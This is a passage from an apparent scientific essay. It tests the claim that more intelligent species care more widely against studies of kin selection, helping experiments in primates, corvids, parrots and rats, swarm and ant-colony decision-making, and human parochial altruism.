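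Ground squirrels with living relatives seem to call whether or not those relatives are present, though the evidence is thin. If a researcher puts unrelated pups in a red squirrel's nest, the mother raises them as well as her own. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female recognises an orphan by having known its mother as a neighbour. This is plausible, since *Red squirrels use territorial vocalizations for kin discrimination* (Wilson, Goble and colleagues, 2015) describes how the squirrels distinguish relatives by voice.

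Simple cues can also lead an animal to help unrelated individuals. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick is in its nest and begging. In a six-year study of eastern grey kangaroos, about 3% of young were adopted. The adoptive mothers weren't closely related to the young or to each other, and adoption didn't improve the young's survival. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* concludes that the mothers probably mistook the young for their own.

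The warbler helps a member of another species because it mistakes that animal for kin, so the fact that its help reaches beyond its family, while the red squirrel's does not, doesn't mean it understands others better. Evidence that intelligence widens concern has to come from animals that help a non-relative without mistaking it for kin.

### The dispute over kin selection

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that biologists could explain insect colonies with ordinary models of natural selection, without Hamilton's theory. They wrote that his rule "almost never holds". The next year, more than a hundred biologists, including Sherman and Hatchwell, signed a reply saying that the theory is as general as natural selection.

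In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, Van Veelen (2025) thinks the two sides were largely arguing about different versions of the rule. In one version, B and C are estimated from the population by regression, and the rule always predicts correctly whether a gene will spread. A rule with no social term does too, if its cost is estimated the same way. These estimates of B and C describe the real effects of helping only if those effects simply add up.

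Genetic relatedness often doesn't set the limits of whom animals help. Suppose that an animal loses one offspring by helping, and that each partner gains three if both help but nothing if only one does. If r is the partners' relatedness and p is the share of the population that helps, a helper's chance of having a partner that also helps is r + (1 − r)p, as in step 2 of the derivation. Helping spreads if three times that chance is more than 1. Between full siblings the chance is above one half, so helping can spread even when it is rare. Between strangers r is zero, so helping spreads only once more than a third of the population does it. Helping could therefore start among kin and later spread to strangers. But by then the average helper gains more than it loses, so its help is no longer a sacrifice.

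The dispute has little effect on the field studies. Hatchwell's team found that each additional helper improved the chicks' prospects by a similar amount, so the simple rule is reasonable for long-tailed tits. But Andrew Bourke's 2014 review found only 12 studies of natural populations with enough data to test the rule explicitly, and only three were of vertebrates.

In 2020, Tomas Kay, Laurent Keller and Laurent Lehmann reviewed dozens of theoretical models meant to explain altruism without kin selection. In every model, offspring stayed near their parents and animals interacted with their neighbours, so the helpers were usually helping relatives.

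## Are the more intelligent species the more helpful ones?

Kinship explains much of who helps whom, but some animals also help companions that aren't close relatives. If Doctor and colleagues are right, more intelligent species should do this more. Researchers have given primates, crows and parrots the same standard test of helpfulness, and some of the highest-scoring species are not known for their intelligence.

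### Pulling for others

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested 24 groups of primates from 15 species, including kindergarten children in Zurich. The apparatus in this *group-service task* is a board outside the cage. An animal that pulls a handle brings the board within reach, and the board slides away again as soon as it lets go. The task has several stages:

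1. In training, the food is next to the handle, and each animal learns to pull and feed itself.
2. In the test, the food is too far from the handle for the puller to reach, so pulling can only feed someone else. There are five sessions of 70 trials.
3. On alternate days there is no food, which shows how often the animals pull for fun.
4. If a group keeps delivering food, the experimenters cover the food with mesh so that no one can take it. Animals that pull merely because they see food should carry on pulling.

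A group's score is the percentage of trials, over the last two test sessions, in which an animal got food from a companion. Food counts only if it came from an animal that pulled more in the test than in the sessions without food.

The lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, delivered food in 98.6% of trials in their last session. Common marmosets also delivered food much more often than chimpanzees, although a chimpanzee's brain is about fifty times as large. Among the 14 non-human species, those with larger brains tended to deliver slightly less. When Burkart and colleagues added the children, who have large brains and delivered a lot of food, this trend disappeared.

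The best predictor of helpfulness was how much care infants get from anyone other than their mother. In marmosets and tamarins, fathers and older siblings carry the infants and give them food. Shared care was a better predictor than brain size by 19.9 points on the AIC, the measure of fit that MacLean's team used for self-control, which corresponds to odds of about 20,000 to 1. Shared care was also a better predictor than social tolerance (how evenly a group shares out food that any member can take), pair bonds or cooperative hunting. The children's score was close to what the trend in other primates would predict from the amount of shared care in humans.

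Because brain size correlates fairly well with G in primates, this result counts against the claim that more intelligent species are more helpful. However, Burkart and colleagues tested only one group of most species, and chimpanzees were the only great apes tested besides humans. The support for shared care is also weaker than the odds suggest. Marmosets and tamarins probably inherited how they raise young from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

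### Crows and their relatives

About 40% of species in the crow family are *cooperative breeders*, meaning that some birds help raise young that aren't their own. The habit occurs in several separate branches of the family, so crows are a useful check on the primate result. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the task for 72 birds of eight species in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020). A bird that lands on one perch tips a seesaw, which brings food within reach of another perch. The bird has to stay there until a companion takes the food.

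Birds from cooperatively breeding species landed on the delivery perch more often, but the pattern differed between the sexes. Females landed more often if their species bred cooperatively, and males if their species nested in colonies. The result for males held up whichever species Horn and colleagues left out of the analysis, but the result for females held up in only two of eight such checks, so it could easily be due to chance.

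Horn and colleagues suggest that males in crowded colonies give food to show off their quality without fighting, and that females do it to keep helpers around for the breeding season. The explanation for females is a little awkward, because most wild helpers in many of these species are male. Horn and colleagues proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and each needs its own test.

The study didn't measure intelligence, but the scores don't seem to rise with it. Ravens do about as well as great apes on many problems, yet they delivered food in only 21% of trials. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* also found that young ravens seldom gave a companion something it could trade for food. Azure-winged magpies, which are much smaller, delivered food in 98% of trials in one group and 64% in another. One group of New Caledonian crows reached 70%,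 but a single young bird made almost all the deliveries.

### How stable are the scores?

The scores can change a great deal with the method and the group. In an earlier experiment, African grey parrots passed tokens to a partner that could trade them for food, while blue-headed macaws did not. But when Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) gave both species the group-service task in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, the macaws delivered food in 94% of trials and the greys in 25%.

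The greys had started at 85%. They kept landing on the delivery perch throughout, so they may still have been willing to help while a dominant bird kept others away from the food. When Brucks and colleagues repeated the test after a break, the greys delivered food in 82.5% of trials. Only one macaw and no greys landed significantly more often in the test than in both control conditions. We can't say from this evidence which species is more helpful.

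Results for Japanese macaques differ even more between studies. Burkart's captive group scored zero. Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, tested 25 macaques from a troop of about 170 in a large forested enclosure in Austria. Nine of them delivered food to others in 69% of trials. On average, each of these nine gave food 19 times and received it four times. They gave more than ten times as much to each relative as to each non-relative.

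This score is probably somewhat inflated. Only three macaques pressed the handle more in the test than in both control conditions, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues included others whose test presses exceeded those in only one control condition. A group's score also depends on whether any animal delivers food, so a few generous animals can raise the score of a large group. Even so, a change from 0% to 69% within one species is as large as most of the differences between species.

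The table shows scores from the primate, crow and parrot studies. Brucks and colleagues cite the figures for marmosets, capuchins and bonobos from other studies that used the same task. Where there are two figures, they come from two groups.

| Species | Trials with food delivered | Cooperative breeder? |
|---|---|---|
| Lion tamarin | 99% (last session) | yes |
| Common marmoset | 61% (all sessions) | yes |
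| Capuchin | 3% (all sessions) | no |
| Bonobo | 2% | no |
| Japanese macaque | 0%, 69% | no |
| Azure-winged magpie | 98%, 64% | yes |
| Carrion crow | 57% | sometimes |
| New Caledonian crow | 70%, 0% | probably not |
| Jackdaw | 33% | no |
| Raven | 21% | no |
| Eclectus parrot | 98% | yes |
| Blue-headed macaw | 94% | no |
| Galah | 78% | no |
| African grey parrot | 25% | no |

All the cooperative breeders in the table scored above 50%, but so did some groups of other species. Capuchins use tools and solve problems far better than marmosets, yet they delivered hardly any food.

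### Care of young, tolerance and dependence

Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, doubt that shared care makes animals generous in general. Wild marmosets and tamarins give food almost entirely to the young, usually after begging, and adults mostly get food from one another by theft. But the group-service task measures unprompted giving, mostly between adults. The criticism describes wild behaviour fairly, but it doesn't explain why marmosets deliver food in the task and capuchins don't. A strong urge to feed infants might extend to adults when giving is easy. Shared care doesn't guarantee helping, however. Horn and colleagues list experiments in which meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, which are also cooperative breeders, didn't help.

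Marmosets and tamarins also provide evidence on Doctor and colleagues' belief that caring for others makes a lineage more intelligent. Burkart and Carel van Schaik suggested that help with infants might eventually allow larger brains to evolve, because mothers would have more energy to spare. Thornton and colleagues reply that the spare energy could just as well go into having more young. That seems to have happened in marmosets and tamarins, which reproduce faster than any other primates but have small brains for their size. They have had enough time to evolve larger brains, since they split from the ancestors of capuchins at least 20 million years ago, while humans and chimpanzees split only about six million years ago.

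Marmosets and tamarins are a clear case in which care widened but the brain did not grow, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that wider care "necessarily" increases intelligence. However, brain size isn't the same as intelligence, and shared care goes with larger brains in some other groups of mammals.

A second explanation is that helping depends on tolerance. According to the *self-domestication hypothesis*, natural selection against aggression makes animals calmer around one another, and helping follows as a by-product. The success of male birds from colonial species fits this idea, since pairs that nest side by side must tolerate their neighbours. But among the four parrot species, the three territorial ones landed more often than the colonial one. The Austrian macaques also helped more than Burkart's captive group, even though they shared food less evenly, which suggests lower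 tolerance.

Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026) propose that animals help the companions they depend on, whether as babysitters, mates or allies in fights. In *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, they tested this in six macaque species. Two monkeys had to pull the ends of a string at the same time to get food. Groups from species with strict hierarchies succeeded more often, but through fewer partnerships. In the strictest societies, 32% of possible pairs succeeded at least once, compared with 89% in the most relaxed ones. Monkeys were more likely to cooperate if they were related or tolerated each other.

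This task shows how a society can affect the number of partners an animal works with, even among closely related species, but it doesn't test generosity, because both monkeys got food. Researchers can make almost any result fit the dependence explanation, which is its weakness. Eclectus males feed females at the nest, macaws rely on their mates and macaques need allies, so researchers can find some form of dependence wherever they find helping. A proper test would measure dependence first and then predict which animals will help.

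### Do chimpanzees care whether others eat?

Chimpanzees are hard to rank by helpfulness because their results vary so much between tests. In a *prosocial choice test*, an animal chooses between food for itself alone and the same food for itself plus some for a partner. Chimpanzees have usually shown no preference for feeding the partner, even though they would get the same food either way. Yet in other experiments they have picked up objects that a person couldn't reach, and passed useful objects to other chimpanzees without a reward.

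Failing a choice test may not mean that an animal is indifferent to its partner. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a version of the test in which five-year-old children didn't choose to benefit their partner either. Chimpanzees chose to benefit theirs under some conditions, much like seven-year-olds, and both chimpanzees and seven-year-olds became more generous after a partner had been generous to them.

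van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, let chimpanzees choose when to help and whom. At a sanctuary in Zambia, they gave three groups a button that released fruit juice from a distant fountain. A chimpanzee couldn't press and drink at the same time. The 29 chimpanzees that used the button regularly pressed it more as the weeks went on. They pressed it less in a control condition, when the juice came out beyond everyone's reach.

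After about a third of the presses, the chimpanzee that had pressed headed for the fountain, presumably hoping for a drink. The control can't rule out this motive, because the presser couldn't reach the juice in that condition either. But when van Leeuwen and colleagues excluded those cases, pressing still increased over time, so the chimpanzees at least didn't mind others benefiting.

The three groups also behaved differently. In the least tolerant group, the chimpanzees mostly pressed for their own families, while in a more tolerant one they pressed for a wider range of companions. The groups belong to the same species and live at the same sanctuary, so a difference in intelligence probably doesn't explain this.

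Bonobos have a gentler reputation than chimpanzees, but in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022), the adults in a group of 13 failed both the choice test and the group-service task. According to *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, only one helping experiment of its kind has included bonobos, and the apes that handed tools to a distressed partner in it were orangutans, which live mostly alone. The great apes differ little in G, but which species seems most helpful depends on the test.

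### Rats and trapped companions

Rats do surprisingly well in a different kind of experiment, in which a free rat can release one locked in a narrow tube by pushing the door open with its snout. Free rats learn to do this over several days, and they do it for strangers as well as cagemates. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats released strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain, and that living with one was enough. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain when they grew up.

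Critics think the free rat may just want company. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, report that hamsters kept entering a tube even after experimenters had locked them in it. If being in the tube isn't unpleasant, the free rat may not be responding to distress when it opens the door. In Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, rats opened the door more for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which is expected whether they want company or are responding to distress.

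*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* offers better evidence against the explanation that rats only want company. Rats on an anti-anxiety drug opened the tube for chocolate but not for a cagemate. The paper also describes an experiment in which rats let a soaked companion out of a pool of water but left the door shut when the pool was dry. A rat that only wanted company should have opened the door both times. Distress therefore seems to matter in at least some of these experiments, though a rat might help to end its own discomfort at another's distress. Even ants dig and bite at whatever traps a nestmate, so rescue alone is weak evidence of what the rescuer understands.

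Whichever motive is right, the strain results show that living with one unfamiliar rat widened the set of strangers a rat would release, and there is no reason to think the rat had become more intelligent first. Researchers could also give rats a set of unrelated problems before and after they live with an unfamiliar rat, to test the claim that caring more widely makes an animal more intelligent.

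### Outsiders

Most of these experiments test help within a group. Wild chimpanzees and bonobos differ greatly from each other in how they treat neighbouring groups. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. Observers had witnessed 58 of the chimpanzee killings and inferred or suspected the rest. About two thirds of the killings were attacks between communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. Researchers had watched chimpanzees for several times as long as bonobos, but that isn't nearly enough to explain the difference.

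Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported in 2023 that two neighbouring bonobo groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo often spent time together. Members of the two groups groomed one another, shared food and formed alliances. Bonobos that cooperated more within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with outsiders. *Bonobos Share with Strangers* found that captive bonobos would give up some of their food to be with a stranger. When they couldn't meet the stranger, they would still help it get food, but they wouldn't give away food they already had.

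Bonobos and chimpanzees are each other's closest relatives and have similar cognitive abilities, so intelligence can't easily explain why chimpanzees kill their neighbours while bonobos groom theirs. But van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023), in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, found that the two species overlap in how readily they feed side by side, and that an ape's group predicts this better than its species does. The study only measured tolerance within groups, however, and an ape that is relaxed with its companions can still attack strangers.

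Helping companions and accepting outsiders may be largely separate traits. Bonobos deliver little food to companions in the group-service task but can be friendly to neighbouring groups. Chimpanzees cooperate closely on raids, and their planning and coordination make them more dangerous to outsiders.

### Remembering absent companions

An animal can't care about a particular absent companion unless it remembers that companion, and some intelligent animals have very long social memories. In 2023 Laura Lewis and colleagues showed chimpanzees and bonobos pairs of photographs, one of a stranger and one of a former groupmate, while a camera tracked their eyes. The apes looked longer at the former groupmate. A bonobo called Louise looked longer at photographs of a sister and a nephew she hadn't seen for 26 years. In 2013 Jason Bruck found that captive dolphins responded more to the whistles of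 former tankmates than to those of strangers, even after 20 years apart.

The apes' memories of former companions go back much further than any ape is known to plan ahead. These memories don't show concern, because looking at a photograph takes little effort and an animal has good reason to remember its enemies too. The apes did tend to look longer at individuals they had got on well with, which hints at some lasting attachment. To show concern, an ape would have to make an effort for the absent companion, such as saving food for its return.

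### Able to help but unwilling

Levin could reply that the group-service task is the wrong test for an effect of intelligence. Burkart and colleagues deliberately made it simple enough for small-brained monkeys to understand, so it measures the motive to help much more than the ability. Intelligence might enable an animal to help more individuals with more kinds of problems, even if the animal has little wish to help. Goffin's cockatoos, for example, have given partners tools they needed to reach food, and chimpanzees have passed useful objects to one another. Capuchins in a similar test did not pass objects to help a companion get food.

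This is plausible, but it concerns the physical cone (the states an agent can reach), whereas compassion belongs to the care cone. A chimpanzee that understands what its neighbour needs can use that knowledge to help or to attack.

A weaker version of the claim is that intelligence makes help more effective in animals already motivated to help. Burkart and colleagues suggest something similar about human evolution, that our ancestors already had the problem-solving skills of apes and that shared care of children added a motive to use them for others. Humans are the only living primates with both, so we can't test whether the combination reliably widens concern by looking at a second case.

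## Do insect colonies pursue goals beyond the reach of their members?

Marmosets help others much more than their problem-solving would suggest, and worker ants and honeybees are a more extreme case. A worker bee has a brain of about a cubic millimetre and spends her life feeding and defending a colony. In such *eusocial* species, generations overlap, adults raise the young together, and most workers don't reproduce. Kinship explains much of this help, but Levin's theory suggests that the relevant agent may be the colony. Most of the bees that gather a colony's honey die before the winter it is stored for. If the colony is an agent, its goals extend much further into the future than those of its workers.

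### One bee and one colony

*Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that a worker honeybee's brain has about 810,000 neurons, of which 430,000 process input from the eyes. Ants have fewer, and in Stolte (2021), *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, the neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg estimates that a desert harvester ant has about 90,000 brain cells.

A honey bee worker that gathers nectar in June will be dead months before her sisters eat the honey in January. Summer workers live for 30 days on average and winter bees for 130 (Minaud, Rebaudo and colleagues, 2024, *How stressors disrupt honey bee biological traits and overwintering mechanisms*). To survive the winter, a colony needs at least 4,000 to 5,000 bees and a total weight of about 20 kg in autumn, not counting the wood of the hive. It then loses about 39 grams a day, or 5 kg over the life of an average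 winter bee.

Colonies can last for years. Seeley (2017), in *Life-history traits of wild honey bee colonies living in forests around Ithaca*, found that only 23% of new colonies survived their first winter, but established ones lived five or six years on average. Most established colonies also changed queens every summer, so an old colony may contain none of its original bees. Colonies do much worse in some places, such as Germany, where the survival rates in *Population demography of feral honeybee colonies in central European forests* imply that only about one colony in ten lasts a full year.

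The colony's advantage in space is smaller. Foragers can fly several kilometres from the hive, and the colony reaches no further than they do, but it can search in every direction at once. If foragers range up to six kilometres, the colony covers about 110 square kilometres.

A bee colony can prepare for winter without any bee expecting it. Minaud and colleagues explain that cooler weather, shorter days and a lack of flowers reduce foraging and nursing. This changes the levels of chemical signals in the hive, which slows the young workers' development and produces long-lived winter bees. The timing is inherited, as it is when ground squirrels fatten in autumn.

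The bees also regulate their colony's temperature together. Below about 15 °C they gather in a cluster, where bees near the centre produce heat by shivering their flight muscles and those on the outside form an insulating layer. The cluster tightens in the cold and loosens in warmer weather, and its core averages about 21 °C. Keeping the cluster warm is a control-loop goal of the colony, because a single bee can't keep herself warm for long in winter.

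### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, a queen may leave the hive with thousands of workers and settle nearby, often on a branch. Thomas Seeley and other biologists have worked out how such a swarm chooses its next home:

1. **Search.** Scouts look for holes to nest in. A scout that finds one returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees where it is.
2. **Recruitment.** Scouts dance more intensely for better sites. Other scouts follow the dances, inspect the sites themselves and may start dancing too. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one.
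3. **Decay.** Scouts stop dancing after a while however good the site is, as *The neglected bee trees* explains. A site therefore loses support unless its scouts keep recruiting others.
4. **Stop signals.** A scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another. After several such signals, the dancer becomes uncommitted.
5. **Quorum.** When scouts meet enough other scouts at a site, they return to the swarm to prepare it for departure.
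6. **Departure.** *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis* describes how the scouts run over the cluster making short, high-pitched sounds. Excited bees then push through it in zigzags, buzzing their wings. The swarm takes off within minutes, and scouts guide it by streaking through it towards the new home.

The whole process takes hours or days. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* models it with an equation for the share of scouts committed to each site. If we leave out stop signals and new discoveries, support for a site grows at this rate:

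growth per committed scout = ρ × u − α

Here u is the share of scouts still uncommitted, ρ is how strongly the site's scouts recruit others, and α is the rate at which they lose interest. Suppose α is 0.3 per hour for every site, and ρ is 0.6 for a good site and 0.4 for a poor one.

| Scouts still uncommitted | Hourly growth, good site | Hourly growth, poor site |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +24% | +6% |
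| 75% | +15% | 0% |
| 60% | +6% | −6% |
| 50% | 0% | −10% |

At first, both sites gain supporters. As uncommitted scouts become scarcer, the poor site starts losing supporters faster than it gains them, while support for the good site keeps growing. Stop signals widen a small lead. If scouts for both sites are equally likely to give them, each site loses the same number of supporters, which is a larger share of the smaller group. A swarm can therefore choose between two equally good sites instead of remaining split.

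In this model, the swarm can choose the better of two sites without any bee comparing them. The choice may affect the colony's survival for years, but each bee responds only to what she encounters at the time.

### Recovering from damage

A colony of *Temnothorax* ants can live inside a nutshell. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes how a colony finds a new nest after researchers destroy the old one. Workers go out to inspect new sites, and an ant that finds one good enough returns to recruit others, though some ants have higher standards than others. When enough ants have gathered at one site, the colony moves there.

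Harvester ants also regulate their foraging in a decentralised way. Ants waiting inside the nest entrance are more likely to go out when they meet foragers returning with seeds. Foragers return faster when seeds are plentiful, so more ants go out. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* notes that if no foragers return for long enough, such as 20 minutes, no more ants leave. A predator near the nest could cause such a gap, so this rule can limit the colony's losses. According to *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, the colony matches its foraging to the food supply without any overall assessment.

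These colonies reach the same goal by different means, which counts as intelligence under the definition Levin takes from William James. But ant colonies have always lost nests and foragers, so natural selection could have produced both responses.

### Do colonies choose better than single ants?

Better evidence of collective intelligence comes from giving colonies and single workers the same problem. In Sasaki and Pratt's *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (2012), *Temnothorax* ants had to choose among either two or eight nest sites, half of them unsuitable. Inside Science's *When Ants Get Together to Make a Decision* (2012) reports that colonies chose a suitable site about 90% of the time in both tests. Single ants did well with two sites, but with eight they did no better than chance, choosing correctly only 50% of the time, according to Science News.

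A simple vote among ants choosing at random would not have produced the colonies' score. The colonies did better because they divided the work, with each ant visiting only one or two sites. The comparison is a little unfair to the single ants, since a wild colony would not send one ant to choose its home.

Colonies don't always do better, however. In one test, ants chose between a dark nest and a brighter one. Colonies were more accurate when the nests were similar, but single ants were more accurate when they were very different (Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann, 2013, *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*). In the easiest tests, single ants were right 90% of the time and colonies 80%, according to *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013). A single ant that visits both nests can easily tell which is better, but if many ants in a colony happen to find the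 worse nest first, they may reach a quorum before others can recruit support for the better one.

*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises other differences between colonies and single ants. An unattractive third option can change a single ant's preference between two nests, but not a colony's. Single ants also take longer to move when two nests are similar, while colonies take less time. Colonies are better than single ants at some choices and worse at others.

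### Do social insects have smaller brains?

If a colony can solve problems collectively, its workers might need less brain tissue. O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Distributed cognition and social brains* by measuring the *mushroom bodies*, parts of the insect brain involved in learning and memory, in 29 solitary and social wasp species. Social species had relatively smaller mushroom bodies than solitary ones, but among the social species colony size made no difference.

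The result fits the idea that communication can replace some individual problem-solving. But the social wasps may have inherited colony life from one or two ancestors, so the 29 species may provide only one or two independent comparisons. Size is also a crude measure of what a brain can do, as O'Donnell acknowledges in Yong (2015), *The Distributed Brainpower of Social Insects*.

Other insects show no consistent relationship between social life and brain size. In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which some ants with larger colonies had relatively larger brains, while fungus-growing ants with larger colonies had relatively smaller ones. Some social bees have larger brains than solitary bees, though diet and life history also matter. In the team's own study of 11 harvester ant species with similar diets, workers from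 larger colonies had heavier brains only because their bodies were bigger. Colony size did not predict relative brain size or how much energy the brain used.

Division of labour might explain some of these differences. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes a proposal that brains should grow with social complexity in small societies, where each insect does many jobs, and shrink in large ones, where workers specialise. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* offers a similar explanation for the enlarged mushroom bodies of female orchid bees, which live in very small groups and do several jobs over their lives. The explanation is plausible, but the wasp study found no effect of colony size or of how distinct queens and workers were, and both should matter if specialisation reduces the need for brain tissue.

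### Rescue and wound care

*Megaponera analis*, an African ant that raids termite nests, carries its injured home. Erik Frank and colleagues report in *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* that a colony rescued 9 to 15 ants a day. When the researchers made injured ants walk home alone after nestmates had picked them up, 32% died on the way, mostly caught by spiders, compared with 10% of healthy ants.

The ants also treat nestmates' infected wounds with antimicrobial secretions from a gland, which reduced deaths among infected ants by 90% in *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*. Infection changes the chemicals on an ant's body surface, which is probably how nestmates recognise the infection.

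Chemicals also seem to trigger the rescues. *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?* reports that two compounds from a gland at the jaws can prompt *Megaponera* workers to carry a nestmate home. Workers still rescued ants whose sound-producing organ the researchers had painted over, so sound isn't necessary. The trigger varies between species, since secretions from the same gland don't prompt *Formica cinerea* workers to free a trapped nestmate.

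Ants that try to free a nestmate from an antlion, an insect larva that traps prey in sand, may be caught themselves. *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help* found that dying ants don't summon rescuers. This makes sense under kin selection, since a dying worker can do little more for her relatives and a rescuer might be lost as well.

*Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* counts 25 ant species known to rescue others and describes the behaviour as kin-selected. Such help can be effective and can burden the rescuer, but it doesn't show concern beyond the colony. If we treat the colony as the agent, wound care is more like a body healing a cut than like compassion.

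### Is the colony an agent?

*Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) argues that all intelligence is collective, in brains as well as in beehives and termite mounds. Its example is a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Cells in the rat's paws touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food. No single cell experiences both, and the memory linking the two experiences belongs to the rat as a whole.

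On this reading, a honeybee colony is an agent whose goals extend across seasons. One bee stores honey and another eats it, just as some of a rat's cells press the lever and others receive the food. Colonies also choose well among eight nests when their individual members can't. The colony therefore has more distant goals and greater intelligence than its members, as Levin's claim predicts.

The analogy with the rat is incomplete, however. We know that the rat has learned because the food changes what it does next. A colony that learned in the same way would change how it stored food in the summer after a hungry winter. None of the evidence so far shows this, and selection alone could have linked summer foraging to winter survival.

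Critics can therefore accept that colonies achieve distant results but deny that this makes them good at solving problems in general. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* supports them on nest choice. In its model, an ant that visits a nest either accepts it or keeps searching, and is more likely to accept a better one. The colony can thus make sophisticated choices without any ant comparing nests. Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010), in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*, similarly suggest that deciding together lets ants tackle larger problems without giving them wholly new abilities.

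The fact that each ant follows a simple rule doesn't rule out intelligence in the colony, since neurons also follow fairly simple rules. The stronger objection is that a colony's flexibility and its long-range preparation come from different activities. A swarm chooses flexibly among places it has never encountered, but it does so within days, whereas preparations for winter begin months ahead and follow inherited responses to the season. The presence of both in one colony doesn't show that either depends on the other.

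*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) includes social insects among its examples of collective intelligence. It also reports the objection that very broad definitions could make any responsive system count as cognitive. Levin, a co-author, applies the same practical test to minds and goals: whether attributing them to a system helps us predict and control it. By this standard, it may be useful to say that a swarm *chooses* a nest, but we would still need evidence that saying it *plans* for winter helps us predict anything we couldn't predict from its inherited responses.

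### Measuring a colony's intelligence

To test whether more intelligent colonies have more distant goals, we need a measure of intelligence that doesn't include how long the colony lives or how much food it stores. The total number of neurons won't work, because neurons in different bees communicate only through the bees' behaviour. A winter cluster of 5,000 honeybees has about four billion neurons, slightly more than a capuchin monkey, but they aren't connected in a single brain. The search-efficiency score K isn't enough by itself, because it tends to rise with the distance to the goal.

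An unfamiliar puzzle that either an individual or a group can attempt would be a better test. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had ants and people manoeuvre an awkwardly shaped load through narrow gaps. IFLScience reports that ants did better in larger groups. Popular Science describes a later study from the same laboratory, in which larger groups of longhorn crazy ants gained the most on harder mazes. Larger groups solved the problems better, but their goal was still to move an object a short distance.

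Even here, researchers would have to allow for the advantage of numbers. If one ant has a probability p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of n ants working separately will solve it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single ant has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten ants working separately will solve it. A group of ten shows collective problem-solving only if it succeeds more often than that. Researchers could give colonies of many species several such puzzles, scaled to the size of the ants, and see whether the same colonies do well on all of them.

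A separate experiment could test how far ahead a colony can learn to prepare. Researchers could keep honeybee colonies in large greenhouses, release a scent bees don't normally encounter, and cut off the nectar eight weeks later. They would repeat this several times, replacing the queen between rounds. Other colonies would get the same scents and shortages in random order. Since summer workers live about 30 days, few if any would be exposed to both the scent and the shortage that follows, just as no single cell in the rat is exposed to both the lever and the food.

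If the first group learned to store more honey or raise fewer young after the scent, the colony would have learned something none of its members could have learned alone. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with other species that store food and, controlling for shared ancestry, test whether the best puzzle-solvers also learn to prepare furthest ahead. If colonies solved the puzzles but never learned to prepare for the shortage, that would favour the critics' view that honeybees prepare so far ahead because of natural selection rather than the colony's intelligence.

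## How strongly do humans favour their own group?

Humans are the best evidence for the claim that more intelligent species care more widely. Some people donate a kidney to a stranger, and no other animal is known to help strangers on another continent. But people also fight wars, and many make sacrifices for their own group but are indifferent or hostile to everyone else. Researchers call this combination *parochial altruism*.

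### Paying to protect one's own

The economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr looked for parochial altruism in two clans in Papua New Guinea that were not hostile to each other (*Beware of the Others?*, 2006). In their game, a giver gets 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decides how much to share with a receiver. An observer has 5 kina and can spend up to 2 on punishing the giver, who loses 3 kina for each one spent. The researchers varied which players came from the same clan.

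| Players from the same clan | Punishment for an unfair split |
|---|---|
| Receiver and observer | strongest |
| All three | strong |
| Giver and receiver | weaker |
| Giver and observer | weaker |

Observers mainly protected victims who belonged to their own clan, and were more lenient when the giver belonged to it too. Givers were also more generous within the clan, and not just because they feared punishment. Bernhard and her colleagues estimated that 57% of the average gift within a clan was voluntary, compared with 20% of the average gift to the other clan. Some observers still spent their own money to punish unfairness when both the giver and victim were outsiders.

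### How large is the preference?

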